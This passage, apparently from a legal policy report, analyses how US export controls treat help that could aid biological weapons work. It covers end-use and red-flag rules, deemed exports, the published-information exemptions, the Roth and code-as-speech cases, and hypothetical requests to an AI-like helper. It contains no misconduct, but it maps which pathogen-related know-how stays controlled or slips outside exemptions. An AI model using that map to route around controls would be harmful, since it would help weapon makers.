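The knowledge test differs slightly from the one in 744.4. An exporter must know that the recipient *will* use the item for a weapon, but a US person must know only that the service *may* assist the weapons work. It is more sensible to read "may" as referring to how useful the help is than to read it so broadly that it could cover any microbiology teacher who knows a student might one day misuse a lesson. On the narrower reading, a person who knows about a weapons programme cannot excuse the help by saying that it might have made no difference, but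 a person with no reason to suspect a programme is not breaking the rule.

Public information can be part of a violation because the rule restricts the service, not the information. BIS excludes published information and fundamental research from a related set of restrictions on support for advanced chip production, but it has written no such exclusion for weapons. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that the rule applies even if all the underlying research is published. It argues that this does not conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because BIS controls what people do and not what they release to the world. That argument is convincing for shipping or financing but weaker when the service is only an explanation. This weaker case matters to AI companies and to people who test whether models give dangerous answers.

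The rule has no exception for friendly countries when the weapon is chemical or biological, but for nuclear explosives and missiles BIS restricts support only in or by certain countries. Category XIV agents also have no exemptions for allies, which is consistent with the US policy that no customer for a biological weapon is acceptable.

### The nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 810

BIS's rule on US persons does not apply where another department already requires a licence. The regulations listed in the eCFR include 10 CFR Part 810, under which the Department of Energy controls assistance to foreign nuclear activities.

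Under Part 810, Americans need authorisation to train foreign staff, act as consultants or share unpublished know-how for listed activities such as enriching uranium, making reactor fuel and reprocessing spent fuel. Less sensitive work, such as help with an ordinary power reactor, is already authorised for many friendly countries. Help with enrichment or reprocessing needs specific permission whatever the destination, because both can produce material for a bomb.

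Under Part 810, the government does not have to show that the helper knew of a weapons purpose. The rule covers help with a civilian enrichment plant, because the same skills and equipment could serve a military one. It excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. Part 810 is therefore stricter than BIS's rule when the helper's purpose is innocent, but more lenient when the information is public.

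Of the four rules, this one is the most similar to sorting AI requests by task. It lists the sensitive kinds of help in advance and takes into account both the activity and the recipient's location. However, its subject is easier to regulate than biology, because very few organisations enrich uranium and governments know them well. Thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories grow bacteria, so an equally detailed biological list would cover much harmless work.

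### Purpose-based rules and "red flags"

The case for rules about purpose is that a weapon maker needs a lot of ordinary help. A list that included sterile technique, small fermenters and basic repairs would require licences for much of biology. According to CSET, regulators created end-use controls in the early 1990s to deal with widely available items that are still useful for weapons. These controls let a government forbid the supply of such items to a known weapons programme without listing them. Innocent users can still ask the same question or buy the same machine without a licence.

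CSET sees a similar use for controls on help given for a weapons purpose in AI policy, where officials may be unable to write clear technical thresholds for dangerous systems. It notes that the law already forbids US persons from using an AI model to help develop a biological weapon, wherever the model came from. But a prohibition does not stop people who are willing to break the law, and it gives developers little guidance on whether a model should answer a particular question.

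Suppliers seldom know what their help will be used for. Weapon makers have good reason to lie about their plans, so a rule that applied only to suppliers who were certain of those plans would cover very few.

The EAR address this by treating two other states of mind as knowledge. According to CSET, exporters have knowledge if they are aware of a "high probability" that the recipient will use the item for a weapon, or if they deliberately avoid learning the facts and the export does go to a weapons programme. A sales manager therefore can't escape the rule by telling staff not to ask what a suspicious order is for.

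BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance adds a duty to look into "red flags", meaning unusual circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. Typical examples are a buyer whose business has no need for the product, or one who refuses routine installation and training. An exporter who notices a red flag must resolve the suspicion before going ahead. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer has said and need not investigate every order.

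This answer works when the supplier is careless or wilfully blind, but less well when the buyer is a skilled liar. A buyer with a plausible company, a sensible order and a consistent story may raise no red flags. The method also requires information that the supplier can check. For its chip controls, BIS expects companies to review public information, market data and the customer's statements about end use. A supplier of industrial equipment can usually do this, but a person answering an anonymous question usually cannot.

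A helper can also be too suspicious. Treating every mention of a pathogen as a red flag is a return to filtering by name. The "high probability" standard gives some protection against this, because a mere possibility of misuse does not count as knowledge. But it does not establish how much weight to give an angry remark or an obvious joke.

List-based rules apply whatever the user says and whatever the helper believes, but they miss ordinary help. Export law combines them with purpose-based rules, so a person who hides a weapons purpose may still need a licence for the most sensitive items, and a person who reveals one loses access even to ordinary items.

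### Requests B and E

Request B, for a company's unpublished process for growing a listed bacterium, normally falls under dual-use controls. If the strain is natural and the process only produces more of it, the process is not technical data. It becomes technical data if the strain has one of the genetic changes in Category XIV, or if the process also turns the culture into one of the physical forms the category covers. A foreign recipient would then need to obtain it under State's rules, and being from an allied country would help very little.

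The recipient's purpose can determine whether a licence is needed, even for a natural strain. Since BIS relaxed its rules in 2023, the company may be able to send its process to some allied countries without a licence. If it knows that the recipient wants to make a weapon, 744.4 requires a licence for those countries too. If it has no warning of this, only the list applies. For B, the list therefore matters more than the purpose rule, because the request itself concerns sensitive information and a user with bad intentions need not mention them.

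Request E, by contrast, is a routine laboratory question from a user who has said that they want a weapon. Because the question is routine, the answer is probably taught in universities and falls outside the definition of technical data. The answer also fails the test for dual-use technology unless it is peculiar to a listed item. If the answer is public, sending it does not breach 744.4 either, despite the user's stated purpose.

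The rule on US persons is the most likely to apply. The user has revealed a weapons purpose, which a helper usually would not know about. A US person who continues to help may therefore be performing a service that benefits the development of a biological weapon, even if the answer is in a textbook. The helper would still have to judge whether the statement was serious, and a believable threat is at least a red flag to resolve before answering. If the user is a foreign person and the question is part of work on a Category XIV agent, the answer could also be a defence service.

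This result has two limits. First, CSET points out that export controls do not cover activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreign person, so for an American user in Ohio the relevant law would be the criminal ban on biological weapons. Second, the rule depends on what the helper knows. If the same user returns under another name and asks the question without mentioning a weapon, a helper who cannot connect the two conversations has no reason to refuse.

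## When telling someone counts as exporting: release and deemed exports

Most of these controls apply only to exports, but an export does not have to cross a border. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled process to a visiting colleague from India, US law treats the conversation as an export to India, known as a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* explains that the rule exists because people pass on design know-how most effectively by working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

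BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exporting to include both sending technology or source code out of the United States, whoever receives it, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the country. Congress also included such releases in the 2018 statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. The State Department's *Purpose and Definitions*, part of the ITAR, covers the same two acts for technical data. If the release happens in a third country, for example when a German company shows an American design to an Indian employee, both agencies call it a deemed reexport.

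A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person, such as a refugee. The rule can therefore apply to tourists, students, diplomats and airline crews. A company counts as foreign if it is organised outside the United States, so the American subsidiary of a Swiss firm is not a foreign person, though many of its employees may be.

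Under the EAR, a deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same information to the recipient's country would need one. The requirement ends when the recipient gets a green card, as BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) confirms, even if their skills, plans and contacts have not changed.

### How a person releases information

Under both sets of regulations, someone releases information by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by exchanging it in speech or writing. The ITAR's licensing rules, in the eCFR, apply equally to disclosures made in person, by telephone, by letter or electronically.

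Inspection is harder to recognise as a release than speech or writing, because a visitor on a laboratory tour sees a great deal. BIS addressed this in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), under which an inspection by sight, sound or touch is a release only if it reveals controlled technology. A visitor who walks past a listed fermenter does not necessarily learn how to build one, but a visiting engineer who studies the open vessel and works out how it contains aerosols may have received production technology.

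In its companion rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the State Department declined to limit the ITAR to "close" examination because some military items reveal technical data without it. But it confirmed that simple attributes such as size and weight are not technical data.

BIS also decided that theoretical access is not a release. If a student's account can open a folder of controlled files but the student never opens it, no release has occurred. The State Department likewise does not treat giving someone physical access as an export. But if the person then reads the files, an export has taken place, and whoever provided the access is responsible for it.

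A scientist who knows a controlled process can travel to a conference abroad but may need a licence to explain the process there. An old version of the ITAR, archived by the privacy group EPIC, did not count "mere travel" abroad by a person who knows technical data as an export. In 2016 BIS considered a separate rule for Americans who use their experience overseas, but decided that the existing rules on inspection and conversation already covered any case in which they reveal controlled technology.

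### Software, passwords and encrypted files

Programmers write source code, which is compiled into object code for computers to run. BIS treats source code as a kind of technology under its deemed export rule but leaves object code out, probably because source code shows how a program works, while running the object code mostly shows what it does. Certain software for designing genetic elements, for example, is on the dual-use list. A foreign researcher visiting Boston can run a compiled copy of it without a deemed export taking place, but showing the researcher the source code may require a licence. Sending either version abroad is still an export.

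State refused a request to exclude object code from the ITAR. It argued that the software remaining on the Munitions List is too sensitive, because the list is now meant for items that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. The two agencies are protecting against somewhat different things. BIS's rule guards against a foreign person learning how to make the tool, and State's also guards against that person being able to use it. (Whether querying an AI model is a release is a separate question, since a user can receive technical information without seeing any code.)

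Under the EAR, a person who uses a password or decryption key to release controlled technology needs the same permission as an exporter, even if they did not know that the file was controlled. A person who only hands over the password or key needs permission if they know that an unauthorised release will result. BIS explained in 2016 that a hacker who breaks into a database is therefore the one who releases its contents. The database's owner is not responsible for the theft unless, for instance, they conspired with the hacker.

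The ITAR are stricter about sharing passwords. An American company needs State Department authorisation to give a foreign person a password that can open unencrypted technical data, even if it does not expect the person to use it. A law firm's note in the National Law Review describes liability for the resulting releases as strict, meaning the government need not prove fault. Criminal punishment does require proof of fault, as the Roth case below illustrates.

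Encryption created a different difficulty. A company that stores files with a cloud provider may not know which country its data are in, so an ordinary backup could be an export. Since 2016, BIS has not treated sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if:

- the data are encrypted before they leave the sender's country and stay encrypted until they reach the recipient's side;
- no third party has the means to decrypt them;
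- the encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective; and
- nobody deliberately stores the data in a country under a US arms embargo.

Data that only pass through an embargoed country while traveling over the internet do not count as stored there. Customers cannot use the exception if their cloud provider holds the decryption keys, because the provider is a third party.

The State Department (2019) later adopted a similar exception for technical data. Its conditions, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, also exclude data sent to or from embargoed countries and require the intended recipient to be entitled to receive the data. The exceptions let people move and store encrypted files, but they do not permit a foreign recipient to decrypt and read a file that would otherwise need a licence.

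### Which nationality counts

A person can have several nationalities, and the two agencies count them differently. BIS looks only at the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Its FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the UK. BIS treats a release to this person as an export to the UK, even if it happens during a visit to Germany or the United States. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country has the stronger connection.

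State counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is currently a permanent resident. In 2016, several commenters asked State to change its definition of "export", and one proposed adopting BIS's test. State refused because it wanted the ITAR to have "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items".

Suppose a researcher in the United States grew up as a Haitian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen too, and has kept both passports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini uses this pair of countries in *US State Department Proposes ITAR Revisions to Remove Prior Citizenship Status Considerations*. Her employer wants to show her an unpublished document about growing a strain of the plague bacterium, but has not yet decided whether the strain is a military item.

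If the strain is ordinary, the document is dual-use technology and BIS treats her as Canadian. The employer probably needs no licence, because BIS relaxed its controls on most listed pathogens for allies in 2023. If the strain has one of the genetic changes in Category XIV, the same document is technical data, and the employer needs authorisation from the State Department, which has to take account of Haiti as well as Canada.

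The outcome also depends on how she acquired her nationalities:

| Her history | Country that counts under the EAR | Countries that count under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian citizen, then also Canadian | Canada | Haiti and Canada |
| Canadian citizen, then also Haitian | Haiti | Haiti and Canada |
| Haitian citizen, then Canadian, and gave up Haitian citizenship | Canada | Haiti and Canada |
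| Haitian citizen, then permanent resident of Canada | Canada | Haiti and Canada |

BIS's test is simple, but it can produce different results for two people who hold the same two passports but obtained them in a different order. State's test avoids this, but it still counts a nationality after a person has given it up.

In February 2022, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) proposed changing the definition of "export" to count only the recipient's current citizenships and residencies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, State had concluded from recent experience that a release should not automatically count as an export to a country where the recipient was once a citizen. The definition in force in September 2026 still includes former citizenships.

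### United States v. Roth

The leading case of a professor punished for sharing technical data with foreign students is that of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee. According to the federal appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Roth* (6th Cir. 2011), the US Air Force hired a small Knoxville company in 2004 to develop plasma devices that could help steer military drones. Roth was a part-owner of the company and a consultant on the project. He knew that this type of funding came with export controls, and he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was controlled.

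Roth wanted two of his graduate students, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai, to work on that phase. After his business partner objected to Dai's involvement, they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation failed, and Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to a test device built for the project.

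When Roth proposed that Nourgostar take over from Dai, the university's export control officer reviewed the project and concluded that the data were controlled. The officer warned Roth not to take any of the data on an upcoming trip to China. Roth went in May 2006 with a paper copy of one report and other project files on a flash drive and a laptop. While there, he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

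In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 counts of illegal export and one count of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The court rejected this argument because the devices were ultimately meant for military drones, and the ITAR cover every stage of developing a defence article.

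The more important ruling concerned what makes a breach wilful, and therefore a crime. Roth argued that prosecutors had to show he knew the items were on the Munitions List, but the Sixth Circuit held that they only had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful. It relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision about selling guns without a licence, and reasoned that people do not export military data by accident in the way they might break a complicated tax rule. Several other appeal courts had taken the same view, though in 1987 the Eighth Circuit had approved a jury instruction that required knowledge of the list. According to Export Law Blog, Roth took the argument to the Supreme Court, where his case ended.

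This standard still protects people who make honest mistakes. The trial judge told the jury that conduct was not wilful if it resulted from negligence, accident or a good-faith belief that it was legal. Roth's contract mentioned the controls and his university had warned him directly, so his case gives little indication of how a court would treat a professor who had neither kind of notice.

The court also upheld his conviction for taking a second military proposal to China on the laptop, although nobody opened the file there. Carrying controlled data out of the country is itself an export, so prosecutors do not need to show that anyone read it. Today's encryption exception would probably not have helped him, because it excludes data deliberately stored in countries embargoed under the ITAR, including China.

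### Technology control plans

Separating the two students' work was a sensible idea, but Roth's team did not keep the reports from reaching the wrong student. Organisations now try to prevent this with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for keeping controlled information away from people who are not authorised to receive it. BIS expects one with each application for a deemed-export licence and looks for six elements:

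| Element | What it might involve in a biology laboratory |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named senior person is responsible for compliance |
| Physical security | Locked rooms and escorts for visitors |
| Information security | Separate folders, limited accounts and logs of who opened each file |
| Personnel screening | Checking each person's status before they join a project |
| Training and awareness | Teaching staff what they may discuss, and with whom |
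| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of accounts, logs and actual working practices |

Logs are useful because only actual access counts as a release. If a laboratory finds that it gave a student the wrong permissions, its logs may show whether the student opened anything. Logs are much less help with conversations, so plans also need training and rules about who works together.

BIS requires a separate application for each foreign person. The applicant must explain exactly what the person will do with the technology, and "for research purposes" is not enough. BIS also asks for the person's education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation for any gaps. Its policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the licence conditions. These normally include a yearly report on the person's immigration and employment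 status, and a written promise from the person to get any authorisation the EAR require before passing the technology on.

A company with a few foreign engineers working on one product can manage these requirements. They are harder for a university laboratory to manage, because students come and go and people often talk about each other's projects.

### Is nationality a good test?

The main objection to the deemed-export rule is that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A US citizen who wants to build a weapon can receive controlled technology from another American without a licence, while a harmless scientist from an allied country may have to wait for one. Under the EAR, the burden on allied scientists is often small because much technology can go to allies without a licence. The burden is heavier under the ITAR and for scientists from non-allied countries, few of whom have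 any connection to a weapons programme.

Defenders of the rule can reply that export law is mainly aimed at governments. A government can recruit, pay or put pressure on its own citizens, and it has the laboratories and factories to use what they bring home, so nationality is relevant even if the individual has no bad intentions. Nationality also determines only who needs a licence. Officials then look at the person's background, and they may take an employer into account. For example, if a scientist is on sabbatical from an Indian organisation on the US list of restricted entities, BIS treats a release to the scientist as a release to the organisation.

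BIS's rules for companies abroad rely less on nationality. A foreign company that lawfully holds US technology can sometimes share it with employees from other countries without a new licence, for example by screening them for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries, such as regular travel there, business relationships or a salary from one of them. Under the regulation, nationality alone does not prohibit access, but an employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise.

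The reply is reasonable for state programmes, but even there nationality misses some important cases. Chi Mak, an engineer at a Californian defence contractor, was a naturalised US citizen, so his colleagues could share technical data with him without making a deemed export. A jury later convicted him of attempting to export a defence article to China. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the export law violated the First Amendment. The law could punish the attempted export, but the nationality test did not restrict his access to the data.

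The reply is much weaker when the concern is a lone scientist or a small group without government backing. Such people may want to attack their own country, in which case checking their citizenship would not stop them, but checking their work, institution or reasons for asking might.

### Request B from three people

Suppose three people in the United States ask the company in request B to explain its unpublished process for growing the bacterium. One is a US citizen. The other two, a Canadian and an Iranian, have no green card or other nationality. The strain is ordinary, so the EAR apply.

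Explaining the process to the US citizen is not an export, so the company needs no export licence. The same would be true of explaining it to an Iranian with a green card.

If a company in the United States explains technology relating to a listed bacterium to a Canadian there, that is a deemed export to Canada. The company can probably do this without a licence, but it has to check the control list entry for that bacterium first.

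Explaining the process to the Iranian is a deemed export to Iran, and the company needs a licence to share any part of it that counts as controlled technology. BIS would be unlikely to grant one, even if the person were a vaccine researcher who had lived in the United States for years.

If the company answers by email, the recipient's location matters too. Sending the explanation to the US citizen while they were in Iran would still be an export to Iran. An online service applying the rule would therefore have to know where its users are, which countries they are citizens or permanent residents of and, for people with more than one such status, which one they obtained most recently.

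## Published information and the limits of the exemption

The recipient's nationality doesn't matter once information is public. Under the EAR, an American company can send a published paper on a listed bacterium to a reader in Canada or Iran without a licence. The ITAR and the Australia Group's lists have similar exemptions, but the three definitions of public information differ, mainly in what a person must do before first making something public.

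### Three definitions of public information

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Its examples include libraries, open conferences and public websites, but any other unlimited distribution also counts. In its answers to exporters' questions, BIS explains that copyright is not such a restriction. A doctoral thesis on a controlled technology is published if readers can easily get it from the university library, but not if the only copy is in a department office. A conference is open if any technically qualified person can apply to attend and the audience may take notes.

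BIS holds that the EAR also exempt the act of publishing, because the regulations do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A scientist can therefore send an unpublished paper on a controlled technology to a foreign journal for review. The exemption applies even if publication breaks an agreement with a government sponsor, although the scientist is still answerable to the sponsor.

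When BIS revised its definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called web posting a "loophole", because a site may be obscure and a post may stay up only briefly. BIS confirmed that such posts still count as published. Another commenter pointed out that the definition did not cover information posted by someone who had no right to it. BIS agreed and left those cases to other laws.

The ITAR are stricter. Under § 120.34, information is in the public domain if it is published and generally accessible through one of eight channels, including bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents, open conferences held in the United States and fundamental research at American universities. Websites are not listed. The closest channel is public release in any form, which requires approval from the relevant government department.

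In a 2015 proposal, the State Department said that people need approval before releasing technical data to the public by any route, including a book or a conference talk, and described this requirement as "not new". The proposal would have replaced the eight channels with a general definition that included public websites. It would also have prohibited people from passing on technical data they knew someone else had released without approval. The department never adopted the proposal, but it continued to defend its view of the existing rules in court.

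Stagg, a New York law firm, challenged that view. It wanted to teach people about the ITAR using technical data from books that the government had never cleared for release. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), Judge Leval held for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the firm needed no licence because the ITAR does not require government approval for information in bookshops and libraries to count as public.

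This ruling protects people who repeat what is already public, but not an engineer who wants to publish their own technical data for the first time. State still considers that an export that needs approval. Oddly, this means an author might break the law by publishing a book without approval, while everyone who bought the book would be free to repeat its contents. The court also left open which websites count as public, because Stagg's complaint mentioned only bookshops and libraries.

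The Australia Group has the shortest definition. Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright again makes no difference. The Group does not list channels or mention approval.

| | EAR | ITAR | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on an open website | Exempt | Not a listed channel | Exempt |
| Approval before first release | Not needed | Needed, in State's view | Not mentioned |
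| Draft sent to a foreign journal for review | Exempt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Patents | Granted patents and published applications | Patents available at any patent office | Minimum information needed for an application |

Most knowledge about pathogens falls under the more permissive EAR. The stricter ITAR definition applies to information about the altered or specially processed agents in Category XIV.

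### Patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention, so requiring a licence to read patents would defeat their purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) excludes from the EAR any technology that appears in a patent or published application from any patent office. It also excludes applications that the US patent office has authorised an inventor to file abroad, even if they are not yet public.

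The exemption covers only what is in the published document. A company might patent a new seal for a fermenter but keep secret its notes on how to manufacture the seal reliably. Anyone can then send the patent abroad, but the notes are still unpublished technology. To keep an invention out of the public domain, a government has to order the inventor to keep it secret before the patent office publishes it.

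### Why exempt public information?

One reason to exempt published information is that controlling it is usually futile. A licence requirement cannot remove a paper from the libraries that already hold it, and foreign governments can subscribe to the same journals. This argument is strong for well-known papers but weaker for a file on an obscure website, which a weapon maker may never find unless someone points it out. It also doesn't justify the EAR's exemption for first publication, because the information is still secret at that point and a licence requirement could keep it so.

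Free speech is one reason for the exemption. Requiring permission to publish is a "prior restraint", which American courts treat with particular suspicion. The exemption also helps the government defend the rest of export law. When the Ninth Circuit rejected Chi Mak's First Amendment argument, it noted that the law makes exceptions for material such as published scholarly works. But the First Amendment restricts only American government bodies, so it does not explain why other Australia Group countries exempt public information. Nor does it oblige a private company to explain a published paper to anyone.

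The remaining reason is that science depends on open publication. Researchers can check and build on only the work that they can read, which is why BIS exempts drafts on their way to reviewers. BIS takes the same approach to teaching. A professor may teach a university course on making advanced computer chips to foreign students, and may even discuss unpublished results from the laboratory, but a company's private course on its machine tools is probably controlled. This argument is most persuasive for findings and general methods. It is less persuasive for every practical detail, because readers can often assess a result without being able to reproduce it. Replication does require the detail, however, and it is the most demanding test of a result. (Research that nobody has published yet has its own exemption, with its own conditions.)

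### When someone puts the public pieces together

Suppose ten published papers each describe part of a process. They use different equipment, two of them disagree about a setting, and one contains a misprint. The complete procedure hasn't been published, so to carry out the process, a reader has to know which papers to trust, what order to follow them in and what to correct.

In a 2013 notice, the State Department said that people can rarely apply combined public data to a military item without using proprietary information or creating a data set that is not public. Stagg planned to "aggregate and modify" its examples and feared that this would turn them into technical data. The Second Circuit considered aggregation and modification separately.

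Leval held that "bare aggregation" does not remove information from the public domain, because each fact remains as available as before. Changing the typeface or cutting superfluous text also leaves the information public. Changing the technical content, however, creates new information, which needs a licence if it meets the definition of technical data.

During the case, State argued for an exception to the rule on aggregation. It said that combining public data can create technical data if the purpose is to apply them to a military item and the person has the expertise to do so. The court did not decide whether this was right, because Stagg wanted only to teach. It then dismissed the case as moot, without ruling on whether the licensing system is constitutional.

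The distinction between aggregation and modification is easy to apply to typefaces but hard to apply to the ten papers. If two papers give different values for a setting, a compiler can leave out the wrong value, which looks like aggregation, or correct it, which looks like modification. The reader gets the same instruction either way. An expert's selection can therefore be valuable even if it contains no new facts, because it shows which facts the expert believes.

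State's test accounts for this by including expertise as a factor. The disadvantage is that a document's status then depends on who wrote it and why. The same extracts could be public if a student compiled them for an essay and controlled if a weapons engineer compiled them for a client.

The EAR's definition of published information does not mention compilation. On its wording, facts that a compiler repeats from published sources count as published, but a correction that appears nowhere else does not. The compiler can make the whole procedure published by posting it on an open website, whereas emailing it to one foreign colleague might require a licence for the corrected parts. The EAR thus place fewer restrictions on the disclosure that reaches more people. This result makes little sense as a way of keeping knowledge from weapon makers, though concern for free speech and science can explain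 it.

### Encryption software and firearm files

In two cases, BIS keeps control over published material. One is encryption software in entry 5D002 of the control list, which remains subject to the EAR unless it is object code and the matching source code meets separate conditions. Developers of open-source software can usually meet these conditions, so the rule restricts less than its wording suggests.

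The medium also matters. As BIS confirmed in 2016, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is. The reader of a book has to scan or retype the code before a computer can run it. That takes patience but very little knowledge of encryption, so the distinction is a thin one. (Whether the controls slowed the spread of encryption is a separate question.)

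The other exception covers files for making guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), when many firearms moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. A court order kept the files under the ITAR for more than a year. According to the Federal Register, they came under Commerce's rules on 26 May 2021, when a Ninth Circuit ruling against that order took effect.

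The exception, in section 734.7(c), applies only if several conditions are met:

- the file or information is for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, in one of four control list entries;
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format; and
- it is ready to load into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment, which can use it to produce the item.

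The exception to the exemption covers files that a machine can follow directly, so a published book on gunsmithing is still exempt, as is a web page that explains in ordinary prose how a pistol works.

Both exceptions suggest that the case for exempting public information is weaker if people can use it without skill. A reader of a gunsmithing book has to learn metalwork before they can make a gun, and many readers will give up. A person with the right file and a suitable machine can skip much of that training. In this respect the file is closer to a component, which governments already license, than to a textbook.

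The main objection is that the need for skill is a matter of degree. Someone using a gun file still has to set up the printer, choose the material and assemble the parts, while a reader may need almost no skill to follow a very clear manual. The boundary also moves as tools improve. If software can turn a drawing or a written description into a machine-ready file, a document outside the exception may be only one step away from a file inside it. Once somebody has posted a gun file, others can copy it as easily as any other text, so the argument that controls are futile is just as strong here. The exception can still deter the first posting and keep files off law-abiding websites, which is a more modest aim than keeping them secret.

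The principle has a limited place in current law, as biology shows. A DNA synthesiser can build genetic material from a sequence file, yet section 734.7 has no exception for published genetic sequences. The principle may give a reason for this difference, since a synthesiser produces DNA, not a live pathogen, and turning one into the other takes considerable laboratory skill. That reason would become weaker if machines did more of the work.

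### Free speech and computer code

People who wanted to publish encryption software or design files for guns have argued that code is speech and that the government cannot require a licence to publish it. American courts have accepted part of the argument.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The government told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion with too few procedural limits. The full court withdrew that decision a few months later to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and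 a trial court dismissed the case in 2003. The appeals decision therefore has no force as precedent, although *Bernstein* is often cited for the idea that code is speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The encryption rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they met this standard. Its holding on source code is still the law in the circuit's four states, Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

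In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its designs for 3D-printed guns offline. The company sued in 2015 and asked for an order that would let it publish while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit refused in September 2016. Judge Davis (2016) upheld the trial court's view that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in publishing at that stage. The decision did not settle whether the files were protected speech.

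A later case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, challenges a state law that restricts giving such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The law is not an export control, but the case also raises the question of whether code is protected speech. According to Courthouse News, the trial judge reasoned that the Constitution always protects expressive code but may not protect functional code. He dismissed the case because the company had not explained which kind its files contained. On 12 February 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Krause. The court rejected the argument that all code is automatically speech, and *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that it set out a new five-factor test for deciding when code qualifies.

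Defense Distributed lost this case because of what its complaint left out, so the court did not declare all gun files unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, as long as judges see the code as expressive. Krystal Knapp's *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (The Jersey Vindicator, 2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing in April.

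In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argues that the appeals courts now disagree about whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. Under *Junger*, source code counts as speech, and its function becomes relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's test, some code does not count as speech, so a court never weighs those reasons. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* notes that if the Supreme Court declines the case, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand but will not become a national precedent.

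These cases establish that code can be protected speech and that a dangerous function can justify some regulation. They don't settle whether the government may require a licence before someone publishes unclassified technical information. The one appeals decision that struck down such a system was withdrawn, and the others were decided on narrower grounds. The cases also offer little guidance on scientific prose. A paper that describes a laboratory method is more clearly speech than a printer file, because a person has to read and understand it before it has any effect, so a court that allowed controls on gun files could still reject the same controls on journal articles.

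### Request A, and a harder version of it

Request A is for a summary of published papers on how a listed virus spreads. If the papers are in journals anyone can subscribe to, they are public under all three definitions, and a summary that only rewords their findings needs no licence. Most of this information would be uncontrolled even if unpublished, because knowing how a virus passes between people is different from knowing how to develop or produce it.

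If some of the papers are available only on a website, the EAR and the Australia Group still treat them as public. The ITAR are less clear about online-only publication, but this matters only if the papers contain technical data about a form of the virus that Category XIV covers.

Now suppose the user wants the methods in several published papers merged into one corrected procedure for producing the virus. This request concerns a listed item and a covered activity, so technology entry 1E001 could apply to anything in the answer that is not already public. If the answer only collects the published steps, it probably remains exempt. *Stagg* supports that conclusion, although the court interpreted the ITAR, not the EAR.

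If the compiler replaces a step that fails with one that works, and the replacement isn't in the papers or any other public source, it is unpublished technology and the exemption doesn't cover it. If it is also peculiar to this virus, it passes the "required" test, and sending it to a foreign person may need a licence. The rest of the procedure stays exempt, so the controlled part might be a single line, possibly the one that makes the procedure work.

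For a form of the virus in Category XIV, a corrected step would be technical data. State might also claim control over an uncorrected compilation if an expert had made it to produce the agent. An exporter would have to compare the finished procedure with the papers line by line and, under State's theory, also consider who had compiled it and why, because checking that every source was public would not resolve either case.

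## Fundamental research, and the export licence for the H5N1 flu papers

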